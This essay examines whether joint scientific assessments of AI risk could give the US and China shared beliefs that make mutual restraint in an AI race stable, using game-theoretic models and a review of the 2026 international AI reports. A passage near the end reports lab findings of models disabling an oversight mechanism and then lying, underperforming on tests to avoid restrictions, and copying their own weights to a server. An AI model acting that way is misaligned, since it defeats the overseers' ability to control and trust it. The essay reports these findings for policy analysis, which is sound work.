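# Can Joint Scientific Assessments Give Rival States the Same Beliefs About AI Catastrophe Risk?

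## The proposal and its five premises

Joint assessments of AI risk are reports or statements in which experts from several states, including rivals, set out what the evidence shows about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments commissioned the best-known one at a summit in Britain in 2023, and the United Nations (UN) has since set up a panel to write another. Some people who promote these reports hope they will do more than inform national policy. If the United States and China both believed that racing to advanced AI could end in catastrophe for both, and each knew that the other believed it, the two might hold back out of self-interest. It is harder to determine whether an expert report can produce these shared beliefs than to judge the quality of the report.

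The United States and China matter most here because they own most of the computing power. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) relays an estimate from the UN's panel that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. The benefits of coming first draw such states into a race. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, lists these benefits as influence over technical standards, new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage. It also lists dangers to everyone that haste could create: AI that nobody controls, new weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts, and instability between great powers that escalates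 to war. The catastrophe risk is the probability that racing ends in a shared disaster of this kind.

### Two games, and beliefs about beliefs

In the simplest model, each state can either race, which means developing advanced AI quickly and with less care, or pause, which means holding back. The two states' choices produce four possible outcomes, and much depends on how each state ranks them.

Suppose a state most prefers to race while its rival pauses, because it would then probably finish first. Its second choice is a mutual pause, its third is a mutual race, and its last is to pause alone. This state does better by racing whatever its rival does, since racing gives it the lead if the rival pauses and lets it keep pace if the rival races. Two states with this ranking will therefore both race and get their third choice, although both could have had their second by pausing. Game theorists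 call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If both states come to think that any race, even one they would win, carries a serious chance of shared catastrophe, mutual pause moves to the top of their rankings and racing against a rival who pauses drops to second. The rest of the ranking stays the same. Pausing alone is still the worst outcome, because a rival who races brings on the danger anyway and gets the prize if there is one. The result is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each side prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Mutual pause and mutual racing are both stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone.

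The change in what the two states believe about danger has therefore made a mutual pause possible, which it was not before, at least in a game they play only once. But a mutual race is also still stable, so which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

A first-order belief is about the world, for instance that racing would probably end in disaster. A second-order belief is about what the other side believes. A leader's decision to race can depend on both. Suppose American and Chinese leaders each read the same alarming report in private, and it convinces both. They now share the first-order belief, but neither knows that the other was convinced, or even that the other read the report. An American president who thinks Chinese leaders dismissed it will expect China to race, and will race too, even though the president believes the warning.

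One more layer of knowledge may not remove the doubt. Suppose the Americans learn through a spy that the Chinese leadership is alarmed, but the Chinese leaders don't know about the spy. As far as they can tell, Washington still expects China to race and will act on that expectation, so they have a reason to race themselves. The Americans can see that reason if they think this through. The doubt disappears entirely only with common knowledge, which means each side knows the fact, knows the other knows it, knows the other knows it knows it, and so on. A public event that both sides watch can immediately create common knowledge of the event, which is part of the appeal of a report that both states help produce and receive openly.

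### The instruments

The *International AI Safety Report* is a synthesis of research on what the most capable AI systems can do and what risks they pose. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition with full discretion over the content and made no specific policy recommendations. The states listed as nominating members of its advisory panel include China but not the United States.

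The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. The panel consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, and UN News (2026) describes its role as scientific rather than regulatory. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. The United States and Paraguay cast the two votes against, and WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that China and Russia voted in favour.

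The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings between Western and Chinese scientists who speak for themselves, not their governments, which diplomats call Track II dialogue. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) mentions a gathering of this kind where scientists from both sides discussed "red lines" for AI.

People most often cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as the model. Its scientists write long reports on the climate, and its 195 member governments approve the summaries line by line.

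### Who makes the proposal

The RAND report states the strategic half of the idea most clearly. Its model compares the benefit of being first with the shared harm from haste. It concludes that the United States and China can both have an incentive to cooperate if a "common shared assessment" emerges that the harm is greater than the benefit. Abraham and colleagues add that the two states also need ways to share information, establish common knowledge and verify what the other is doing. They do not explain where the shared assessment would come from. Their model assumes that both countries already see the risks and benefits alike, which is what a joint assessment is supposed to bring about, and they list this assumption among the model's limitations.

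A different group had proposed a way to produce it a year earlier. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on how the world might reach scientific agreement about AI's dangers. The paper that followed, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), is the fullest case for international assessments so far. It argues that managing AI's global effects will require states to coordinate, and that coordination needs a shared, scientifically rigorous picture of the risks. It cites climate change, biodiversity and radiation safety as precedents, describing shared scientific understanding in those fields as a "necessary precondition" for progress, but not a guarantee of cooperation.

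That claim is weaker than the hope described at the start, which is that shared belief would be enough, or nearly enough, to make restraint stable. A precondition is only necessary for cooperation, so one can accept everything in the Carnegie paper and still doubt the stronger claim.

Most of the paper concerns how to produce such an assessment and why that is difficult. AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and they touch national strategic interests more directly. Companies keep much of the best data to themselves. Peer review, the usual test of quality, is too slow for a field in which important work often appears outside journals. Above all, the qualities one would want in an assessment conflict. A narrow report on extreme risks can be quick and deep, but it annoys governments that worry more about missing the benefits of AI, a group in which Pouget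 and colleagues include China, France and many poorer countries. A broad report pleases more governments but gives them more to disagree about, and Britain and the United States might complain that the discussion of risk was getting lost. Independent scientists write better science, but governments accept findings more readily when their own officials have helped to draft them, and those officials may soften the text.

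The paper proposes two reports. The UN would run a slow, wide-ranging process, similar to the IPCC's, in which governments and scientists write the report together. The negotiation is useful in itself because the officials who take part later work on other negotiations and on domestic policy. A separate body would publish a report at least once a year that covers only the risks of advanced AI. Independent academics would control its text, and policymakers would be limited to roles such as endorsing the list of questions. The two efforts would share some experts and events, and the UN would formally request the scientists' report as an input to its own. They should not become too closely linked, because a political fight in one could then delay the other.

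The group struggled to find a host for the annual report. The host had to include at least the countries most involved in developing advanced AI, which in practice meant including China. The network of national AI safety institutes had the technical talent but was a small circle of friendly states. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had decades of experience with annual expert reports, but China was unlikely ever to be an equal partner in it. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was less tied to geopolitical rivalries, but its funding was less secure and it might have little influence with AI companies. For a report that must persuade rivals, the OECD's weakness is harder to fix than the council's, because the council can raise money more easily than the OECD can shed its reputation as a club of Western-aligned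 states.

Events since then have only partly followed the plan. There are now two reports, but the UN's panel consists of individual experts who produce independent findings, while governments meet separately in a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. This is closer to the UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose scientists write the reports without government approval. Pouget and colleagues thought that model was a poor fit for AI, which changes faster and involves far more economic and security issues. They had also warned that a purely scientist-led UN process could forgo the legitimacy that comes from involving member states. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the Safety Report, also co-chairs the UN panel.

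Others also link shared evidence to joint action. When the UN panel's first report appeared in mid-2026, Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders, in a statement published by the United Nations, to "use this shared evidence to act together, and without delay". In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review proposals for AI treaties and list the processes such a treaty would use as building scientific consensus, standard-setting, auditing, verification and incentives. They give the familiar reason for wanting an agreement, which is that competition could lead states to neglect safety.

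### The argument in five steps

Put together, the instrument from the Carnegie paper and the strategic logic from RAND make an argument with five premises:

1. An assessment can say something definite enough about catastrophe risk.
2. The finding reaches the people who decide.
3. They believe it, although a rival helped to write it.
4. Each side can see that the other believes it.
5. With such beliefs in place, both sides hold back.

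The argument needs all five premises. If, for illustration, each had an 80 percent chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold about one time in three. The argument can therefore be rather doubtful even if each premise is plausible. If any premise failed, shared science would not lead to a mutual pause by way of shared belief. States might still pause for other reasons, such as a frightening accident or a treaty that offered them something else they wanted.

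A joint assessment can support restraint only if the evidence does. If it can report only that experts disagree, each government can find its existing opinion in the text, and officials in Washington and Beijing could endorse every sentence yet still differ on whether racing is worth the danger. An assessment might also be definite but reassuring. Abraham and colleagues point out that if both states agree that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so a shared assessment to that effect would leave the race unchanged.

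If a clear finding never got past the scientists, experts in both countries would agree while their governments raced. The British government at least recognises this gap in its notice on the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*, which gives members the job of promoting the findings in their own countries. It is also unclear who "the people who decide" are. They may include company executives as well as heads of government, a complication that the RAND model avoids by assuming that states steer their firms.

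Leaders might read the finding and discount it. A warning that racing is dangerous is convenient for whichever side is behind, and a government that suspects its rival of shaping the warning for that purpose will give it less weight. This strategic discounting can lead both sides to race even if only one of them does it. If China believed the report but the United States thought it was a Chinese manoeuvre, the United States would still have the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma and would race. China, expecting this, would race too, although it would have preferred a mutual pause.

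If the fourth premise failed, both governments would be privately convinced of the risk, but both would still race out of fear of each other. An outside observer would have trouble telling this apart from a world in which neither was convinced, because the governments would behave the same way. Better science would not help, because the leaders would already accept the science but could not tell whether their rivals did. A government that wanted its rival to slow down would have good reason to profess alarm whether or not it felt any.

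Finally, the two states might share the belief, know that they share it, and still race. Mutual racing remains stable in an assurance game, and a state can know that its rival is frightened without knowing that it has stopped. Anyone who thought the danger smaller than the official view would be tempted to run a secret programme, and the other side would find it hard to rule one out. In that case, joint assessments could still improve each country's own precautions, but a mutual pause would require a way for each side to check that the other had paused.

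## The beliefs that make mutual restraint stable

Abraham and colleagues express the line between the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game as a single inequality.

### Where one game becomes the other

In their model, two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less attention to safety. These correspond to pausing and racing, except that a country at the baseline pace still develops AI, but more carefully. One country is certain to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thought in most or all tasks that matter to economies and armed forces. The country that builds it first receives A. The other receives B, a smaller benefit from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country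 still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, the harm from haste.

If a country's rival stays on the baseline, accelerating raises the country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average, but accelerating also brings a loss of c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. When it is less than c, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, another name for the assurance game. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, for example, the gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. Two countries would both race if they put c at 2, but could both hold back if they put it at 3.

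If the rival accelerates, the country bears the shared loss c whatever it does, so c does not affect its decision. The country still gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating, because doing so raises its chance of being first from x back to 0.5. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will therefore accelerate too, however large c is.

The model uses a single c because it assumes both countries already agree about the risk, so we need a different example to show what happens when they disagree.

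### A worked example

The payoffs in this example are illustrative, and the arithmetic was done for this report. Winning the race is worth 1 to a state, losing −1, a catastrophe −9 and a mutual pause 0. Let p be the probability that racing ends in catastrophe, and assume it is the same whether one state races or both do. If there is no catastrophe, a state that races alone wins, and two states that both race each have an even chance of winning.

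| Outcome for a state | Expected payoff | At p = 5% | At p = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 1 − 10p | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| It pauses alone | −1 − 8p | −1.40 | −2.20 |
| Both race | −9p | −0.45 | −1.35 |

If the rival pauses, racing is better than pausing only when 1 − 10p is positive, which requires p to be below 10 percent. If the rival races, racing beats pausing by 1 − p, so racing is better unless catastrophe is certain. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 10 percent and an assurance game when p is above it.

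A state's decision to pause depends partly on q, its confidence that its rival will pause too. Compared with racing, pausing gains the state 10p − 1 if the rival pauses and loses it 1 − p if the rival races. Pausing is the better bet when q(10p − 1) ≥ (1 − q)(1 − p), which simplifies to q ≥ (1 − p)/(9p). A state that puts the risk at 11 percent needs to be 90 percent confident that its rival will pause. The required confidence falls to 63 percent at a risk of 15 percent and to 44 percent at a risk of 20 percent.

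So a state that is only just convinced of the danger will pause only if it is nearly certain that its rival will too, while a more frightened state can act on weaker assurances. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make the same point in general terms about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost all mental work. They argue that the more strongly a state prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, the less confident it needs to be that its rival will comply, so checks on compliance could work without being perfect.

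The 10 percent threshold also depends on how bad a state considers catastrophe relative to the value of winning. If a state rated catastrophe at −99, the threshold would fall to 1 percent. Two governments could accept the same probability from the same report and still play different games, because one cares more about the disaster or less about the prize. Science can narrow a disagreement over p, but it is less able to resolve a disagreement over these values.

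Now suppose one state puts p at 15 percent and the other puts it at 5 percent. The second state will race whatever the first does. If the first pauses, racing gives the second 0.50 instead of 0, and if the first races, it gives −0.45 instead of −1.40. The first state can foresee this, and it expects −2.20 from pausing alone and −1.35 from a mutual race, so it races too. A mutual pause is therefore not stable, although both states would prefer it to a mutual race.

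In this example, a pause becomes possible only when the less worried state's estimate of the risk rises above 10 percent, so an assessment has to persuade that state. Alarming the more worried state further would not help, because even at 50 or 90 percent it would race against a rival it was sure would race.

### Doubts about what the other side believes

Even if both states put the risk at 15 percent, neither may know that the other does. Suppose each thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival puts the risk at 5 percent and will race regardless. Each can then be at most 60 percent confident that the other will pause, but needs 63 percent confidence to pause itself, so both race. If that chance were 30 percent, a pause could hold, provided each expected a rival that put the risk at 15 percent to pause. The science and each state's beliefs about AI are the same in both cases.

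Much smaller doubts can do the same damage when they concern who knows what. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) shows this with two players who have to coordinate although only one of them learns which game they are in. The example is easy to apply to AI. Suppose the danger is usually low enough that racing is the dominant strategy but is occasionally 15 percent, and only American experts find out when it is high. When they do, their computer automatically sends a message to Beijing. A computer there confirms receipt, the American one confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of being lost, and the exchange stops when one is.

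Chinese leaders who receive nothing conclude that the danger is almost certainly low, and they race. American leaders whose computer has sent one message and received no reply know that either the message or the reply was lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, because there could be no reply unless it had arrived. If it was lost, the Chinese received nothing and are racing. The Americans therefore put the chance of a Chinese pause at just under 50 percent, which is too low, so they race. Chinese leaders who received the first message, replied and then heard nothing more reason the same way about the Americans.

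The same reasoning applies at every step, so both sides still race after dozens of confirmations, although each knows that the danger is high, knows that the other knows, and so on for dozens of layers. Rubinstein concluded that even very many such layers can leave the players in a different situation from common knowledge. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on the same game, found that this conclusion still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all together, which resembles much diplomacy.

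The chain of doubt depends on how much confidence the states require before they pause. At a risk of 20 percent, they need to be only 44 percent confident, and the Americans who have received no reply are still nearly 50 percent confident. They could therefore pause, and the reasoning that forced both sides to race would not start.

The same dividing line appears when there are no messages and each government makes its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the danger. Game theorists call this a global game. In the worked example, a state whose estimate is below 10 percent races. A state at 11 percent needs to be 90 percent sure that its rival will pause, but the rival's estimate may be below 10 percent, so it races too. A state at 12 percent must then allow for a rival at 11 percent that races, and the same reasoning leads states with successively higher estimates to race. This stops at the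 estimate where a state would be willing to pause on an even chance that its rival does, because a state has no reason to think the rival's estimate is more likely to be below its own than above it.

Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved a general version of this for games with two players and two choices. As the errors in the estimates become very small, both players end up making the choice that theorists call risk dominant. *Playing it Safe* (2023) explains the test for risk dominance, which compares a player's expected payoffs from each choice when the player thinks the rival is equally likely to take either action. In the worked example, pausing passes the test when (1 − p)/(9p) is below one half, which means p is above about 18 percent. Between 10 and 18 percent, a mutual pause is stable if both states know the danger exactly and know that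 they both know it, but slightly different private estimates are enough to rule it out.

Above 18 percent, the proof needs the extra assumption that at some level of danger a state would pause even if its rival raced. With these payoffs, no such level exists short of certain catastrophe, though there could be one if two racers created more danger than one. Both results also assume that leaders follow the reasoning through many steps and expect their rivals to do the same. Real governments may stop after two or three steps, and a pause could then survive at levels of danger where the theory predicts it would collapse.

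### What a public report changes

In Rubinstein's story, only one side learns about the danger directly, and the other relies on messages between them. A joint report published openly would reach both at once. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) examines a version of the game in which a mediator informs both players in the same way. They can then coordinate on the riskier and more rewarding action if the chance that a message fails is low enough. In the worked example, when the danger is 15 percent, a government that has received the report needs to be 63 percent confident that its rival has also received it and will act on it. If the report is published openly, doubts about delivery should hardly matter.

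Public information also changes the global game. Carlsson and van Damme's result depends on each player being slightly unsure what the other has seen. *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* (2022) points out, for a related model, that several equilibria return if players can work out the true state of the world perfectly. Here, if both governments saw and fully believed a precise figure of 15 percent, a mutual pause would become stable again, although private estimates had ruled it out. A mutual race would also remain stable.

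The effect of partial sharing, as when scientists compare notes at a closed meeting, is harder to predict. *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing* (2015) finds that once players exchange imperfect information, it is no longer an equilibrium for each to act simply when their own estimate passes a threshold. They must also consider what they have told each other.

Publishing a report makes its text common knowledge, but not what leaders privately think of it. Each government can see that the other has received the report and still believe there is a 40 percent chance that the other has dismissed it, perhaps as a rival's manoeuvre. Both will then race, as in the earlier example. If governments publicly approved the findings, that would be some evidence that they believed them, though a government can approve a text it does not believe.

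### When one state is ahead

The analysis so far treats the two states as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give one state a lead in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In their model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses has no risk of causing one and can still win, but it moves more slowly. They vary the size of the lead, how much the winner gains over the loser, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of a safe win.

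The states can end up in any of four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, a catastrophe would be so damaging that both pause. In Preemption, the damage does not outweigh the fear of a rival's victory, so both race. Trust is the assurance game, where it is stable for both to pause or for both to race. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Shared beliefs can fail to produce a mutual pause because of subversion, in which the leader pauses while the laggard races. In an example calculated from the formulas in the appendix, the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states behaved alike, the winner takes the whole prize, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. With little uncertainty about the technology, the leader does better to pause even if the laggard races, since it still wins about 62 percent of the time and does so safely. Racing against a paused leader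 raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, which outweighs the danger to itself. The laggard therefore races, leaving a catastrophe risk of nearly 6 percent, even though the two states agree completely on how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be.

Greater alarm does help in this scenario. With the same numbers, the laggard would also pause once it thought a catastrophe was about 3.6 times as bad as a safe win was good. But a finding that persuades the leader to pause may not persuade the laggard. If the United States is the leader, as its share of the world's computing power suggests, a joint assessment would have to be more alarming to persuade Beijing to pause than to persuade Washington.

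Roussel and colleagues assume that both states agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, and leave differing beliefs to future work. They argue that a mutual pause is becoming more plausible because people now see the danger as greater. Their evidence is mainly open letters by researchers, American opinion polls, and government initiatives such as the AI safety institutes founded from 2023 onwards. This evidence shows little about what Chinese leaders believe, and public concern could rise in a country even if its government kept racing.

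### Racing from fear of losing

Some critics think the whole approach is mistaken. They argue that two governments could agree that the danger is high, know that they agree, and still race because they are more afraid of losing. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a version of this argument for general readers, in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

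*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two states, one of which deploys AGI first at an investment cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader collects its value V, less a share S that goes to the follower. Otherwise both states suffer a ruin of size D. The expected loss from ruin is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels when the state compares the two. The state will therefore deploy as soon as V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that does not depend on D. Yet deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which rises with D. When V is between the two thresholds, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", states deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

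For example, let I be 1, let the system be safe with probability 0.8, and let the follower get nothing. States deploy once AGI is worth more than 1.25. If ruin means a loss of 9, deployment is worthwhile only above 3.5, and if it means a loss of 90, only above 23.75. The deployment threshold stays at 1.25 in both cases, so believing in a larger catastrophe only widens the range of AGI values at which states act against their own interests. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds its fire can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

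The conclusion depends on three features of the payoffs, the first being that the rival will race anyway. Tan compares deploying first with watching the rival deploy and gives no value to an outcome in which neither does. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, c also cancels out once the rival accelerates. The two papers therefore agree on how to treat a rival that is certain to race, but they differ over whether to take its racing as given. Tan says explicitly that the paper treats the race as already under way. If each state could stop and see that the other had stopped, the size of the catastrophe would matter to the decision again.

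For the suicide region to exist, the follower must also get almost nothing. In the numerical example, with ruin at 9, suppose the follower kept 40 percent of the value. States would then deploy only above 6.25. Deployment would be worthwhile above about 5.8, so the suicide region would disappear. Tan therefore recommends sharing the prize and making developers liable for unsafe deployment. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) builds on the same model and proposes a voluntary scheme that would pay for itself out of the surplus from the race. Such measures change the payoffs, so they could be useful even if every expert already agreed about the danger.

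Fear of defeat can seriously weaken restraint even when its effect is less extreme than in Tan's result. Suppose losing is as bad as catastrophe in the earlier worked example, at −9 instead of −1. The threshold at which the game changes stays at 10 percent, because a state whose rival is pausing has no defeat to fear. But a state that puts the danger at 15 percent now needs to be 89 percent confident that its rival will pause, up from 63 percent. If the states' private estimates differ slightly, the danger must exceed 40 percent, up from 18 percent, before pausing is the better choice for a state that gives its rival an even chance of pausing. A mutual pause is still a stable outcome, but it requires far more trust.

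Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which American leaders see a 10 percent chance that their own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build. They would stop if better evidence about Chinese intentions or about AI lowered the 20 percent estimate below 10 percent.

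How bad it is to lose also depends on what the winner would do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that may gain a decisive advantage from AI and a rival that cannot tell whether the state would use that advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. A government's fear of defeat depends on its judgement of the other government's character, and a panel of computer scientists can do little to inform that judgement.

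Tan's cancellation also requires that a state cannot reduce the danger by holding back alone. This is true if catastrophe depends only on the winner and the winner races in any case, but not if two hurried projects are more dangerous than one. In the worked example, suppose one racer creates a 15 percent risk and two create 30 percent. Racing against a racer then has a payoff of −2.70 and pausing has a payoff of −2.20, so a state would pause whatever its rival did. This happens only if the second racer pushes the risk above about 24 percent. Abraham and colleagues list such an effect among the possibilities their model leaves out. An assessment of how much danger a second project adds would bear directly on governments' choice, perhaps more than an estimate of the total.

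Believing that AI is dangerous can also make racing more attractive. If a state thinks its own engineers are more careful than its rival's, it has a reason to get there first for everyone's safety, and that reason grows with the size of the disaster. Tan calls this the saviour premium. If the state has an 80 percent chance of building a safe system and its rival has a 70 percent chance, ruin counts as a loss of 9, and the follower gets nothing, then the minimum value at which the state will deploy falls from 1.25 to 0.125. A report that persuaded both governments that AI was dangerous, but left each convinced that the other was reckless, might make them race faster.

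### Time and visibility

These models mostly treat the race as a single decision, but the prospects for restraint can change when states choose repeatedly. Abraham and colleagues also run their game over many rounds, in any of which AGI may arrive. Until it does, the countries collect the ordinary benefits of AI progress. If careful development brings greater benefits during that time than an open race, and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, the threat of a permanent race can keep both countries developing carefully, even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. The threat is a weaker deterrent when AGI is closer, so an assessment that convinced both governments it was imminent could undermine restraint even while strengthening their belief in the danger.

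Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a model in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Making the model more realistic by adding destabilising new weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes increases the instability. Root nonetheless finds that accumulating catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

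The size of the danger matters differently when rivals can watch each other and adjust. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms, though they think the results might apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses at each moment how fast to develop its technology, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk rises as that gap widens. At low levels of risk, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, racing and "pacing", or keeping roughly in step with safety research, are both equilibria. At high levels, pacing is the only equilibrium.

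This third result shows that shared danger can deter competitors. A firm in this model can rationally slow down alone because its rival, once ahead, also has reason to stop before a disaster destroys its profits. Falling behind lowers a firm's income but doesn't wipe it out, whereas the follower in Tan's model is wiped out. Which model better describes governments depends on whether coming second in AI would put a state at a disadvantage or defeat it, and governments can disagree about that even if they agree on every technical finding.

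Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide their progress for a while before deploying it. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival can respond, which makes speeding up more tempting and pacing harder to sustain. The same would apply to two states that fully shared a belief in catastrophe but could see each other's progress only through released products.

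## What the AI reports say about catastrophe

In the worked example above, a mutual pause is stable only if both states put the danger of a race above 10 percent. A joint assessment can lead them both to that belief only if it makes definite claims about the size of the danger. The two international reports of 2026 are definite about much of what AI systems have done in tests, but they leave the size of the danger open.

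### Who writes the Safety Report

Governments commissioned the Safety Report at Bletchley Park in 2023 to provide evidence for decisions about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many kinds of task.

Bengio and colleagues report that a team of more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The team then sent a consolidated draft to the nominated advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers that included two from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and to reviewers from civil society and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers considered the comments and used those they thought appropriate. The panel gave only technical feedback, so governments could not strike out sentences, as they can when they approve the IPCC's summaries. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views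 of Bengio, any contributor or the governments that supported the work.

This arrangement lets the writers publish an alarming finding that a government dislikes. It also means no government has agreed to anything in the text.

The second edition has a narrower scope than the first, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. It concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, which is close to what Pouget and colleagues recommended. It is the international report one would most expect to be definite about catastrophe.

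### Established and disputed findings on loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. They think this would happen only if AI systems had the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use it, and people deployed them where they had the opportunity.

Bengio and colleagues report a good deal of laboratory evidence on the first of these. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Models also regularly recognise that a prompt is a test, so developers may miss a dangerous ability until the model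 is in use. In at least one study, researchers presented code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to a model as its own, and the model copied them to a new server.

The report states just as firmly that the systems it assessed could not cause a loss of control. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, failed at long tasks, lost track of their progress, and could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. This finding will date quickly, however, because it rests on evidence published before December 2025, and the length of task that agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months.

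Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to merit attention because it could be so severe. They disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave, how people will deploy them, and which combination of abilities would be enough to cause a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the evidence is still insufficient to determine whether the behaviour seen in laboratories would develop into a real loss of control, and they give no probability for it.

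Their range for AI progress to 2030 is also very wide. They present four scenarios from the OECD and call all of them plausible, without saying which is most likely:

- Progress stalls. AI systems quickly do tasks that take people hours, but remain unreliable and need a lot of human help.
- Progress slows. They become useful assistants that can handle longer tasks but cannot robustly learn new skills.
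- Progress continues. They work like expert collaborators and complete many professional tasks that might take a person a month.
- Progress accelerates. They match or surpass people at cognitive work and pursue broad goals on their own.

A government has little reason to worry about losing control of AI by 2030 if it expects the first of these, but strong reason to worry if it expects the last.

The same chapter gives some probabilities, but they concern the speed of AI progress, not the risk of catastrophe. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. Superforecasters, generalists with a good record of prediction, gave 8 percent. The inclusion of these figures suggests that the writers had no objection in principle to publishing experts' guesses.

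Successive editions of the *International AI Safety Report* describe AI systems very differently, but their statements about the likelihood of disaster have changed little. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious". The first full edition, in January 2025, reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw it as a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) repeated this division and noted the lack of consensus. The 2026 edition's summary of expert opinion no longer mentions people who think loss of control is likely, but it is unclear whether opinion shifted or the summary was only shortened.

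### The UN panel's first report

The UN panel has a mandate to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. Two of its members come from China and two from the United States. All 40 members had full discretion over the content of the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report represents a "broad consensus" among them, although no member has to endorse every point.

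The panel covers many more topics than the Safety Report, including health, agriculture, jobs and children's rights. Its executive summary has one paragraph on catastrophe, in which the panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". For example, novices might use AI for cyberattacks or in biotechnology. The panel also writes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that evidence of AI agents violating their instructions is accumulating. It gives no probabilities for these risks in the summary.

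Bengio was more pointed in the statement that the United Nations issued with the report in July 2026. He said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. People who put the danger at 1 percent and people who put it at 50 percent can both accept that. Whether a government would slow down in response depends on whether it requires proof of safety before going ahead or proof of danger before holding back. The panel plans shorter briefs on particular topics, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

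### A reader at 5 percent and a reader at 15 percent

Suppose one government puts the danger of a race at 5 percent and its rival at 15 percent, as in the earlier example where both end up racing. Officials from both could read these two documents carefully and still keep their estimates. They could all agree that loss of control merits attention because of its severity, that today's evidence is insufficient and that nobody can guarantee safety.

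Given the reports' findings, it is no longer reasonable to think that AI systems never deceive the people testing them, or that the systems of 2025 could already escape human control. But the estimates that matter for a pause in the example are just above and just below 10 percent, and the findings on loss of control don't settle which side is right.

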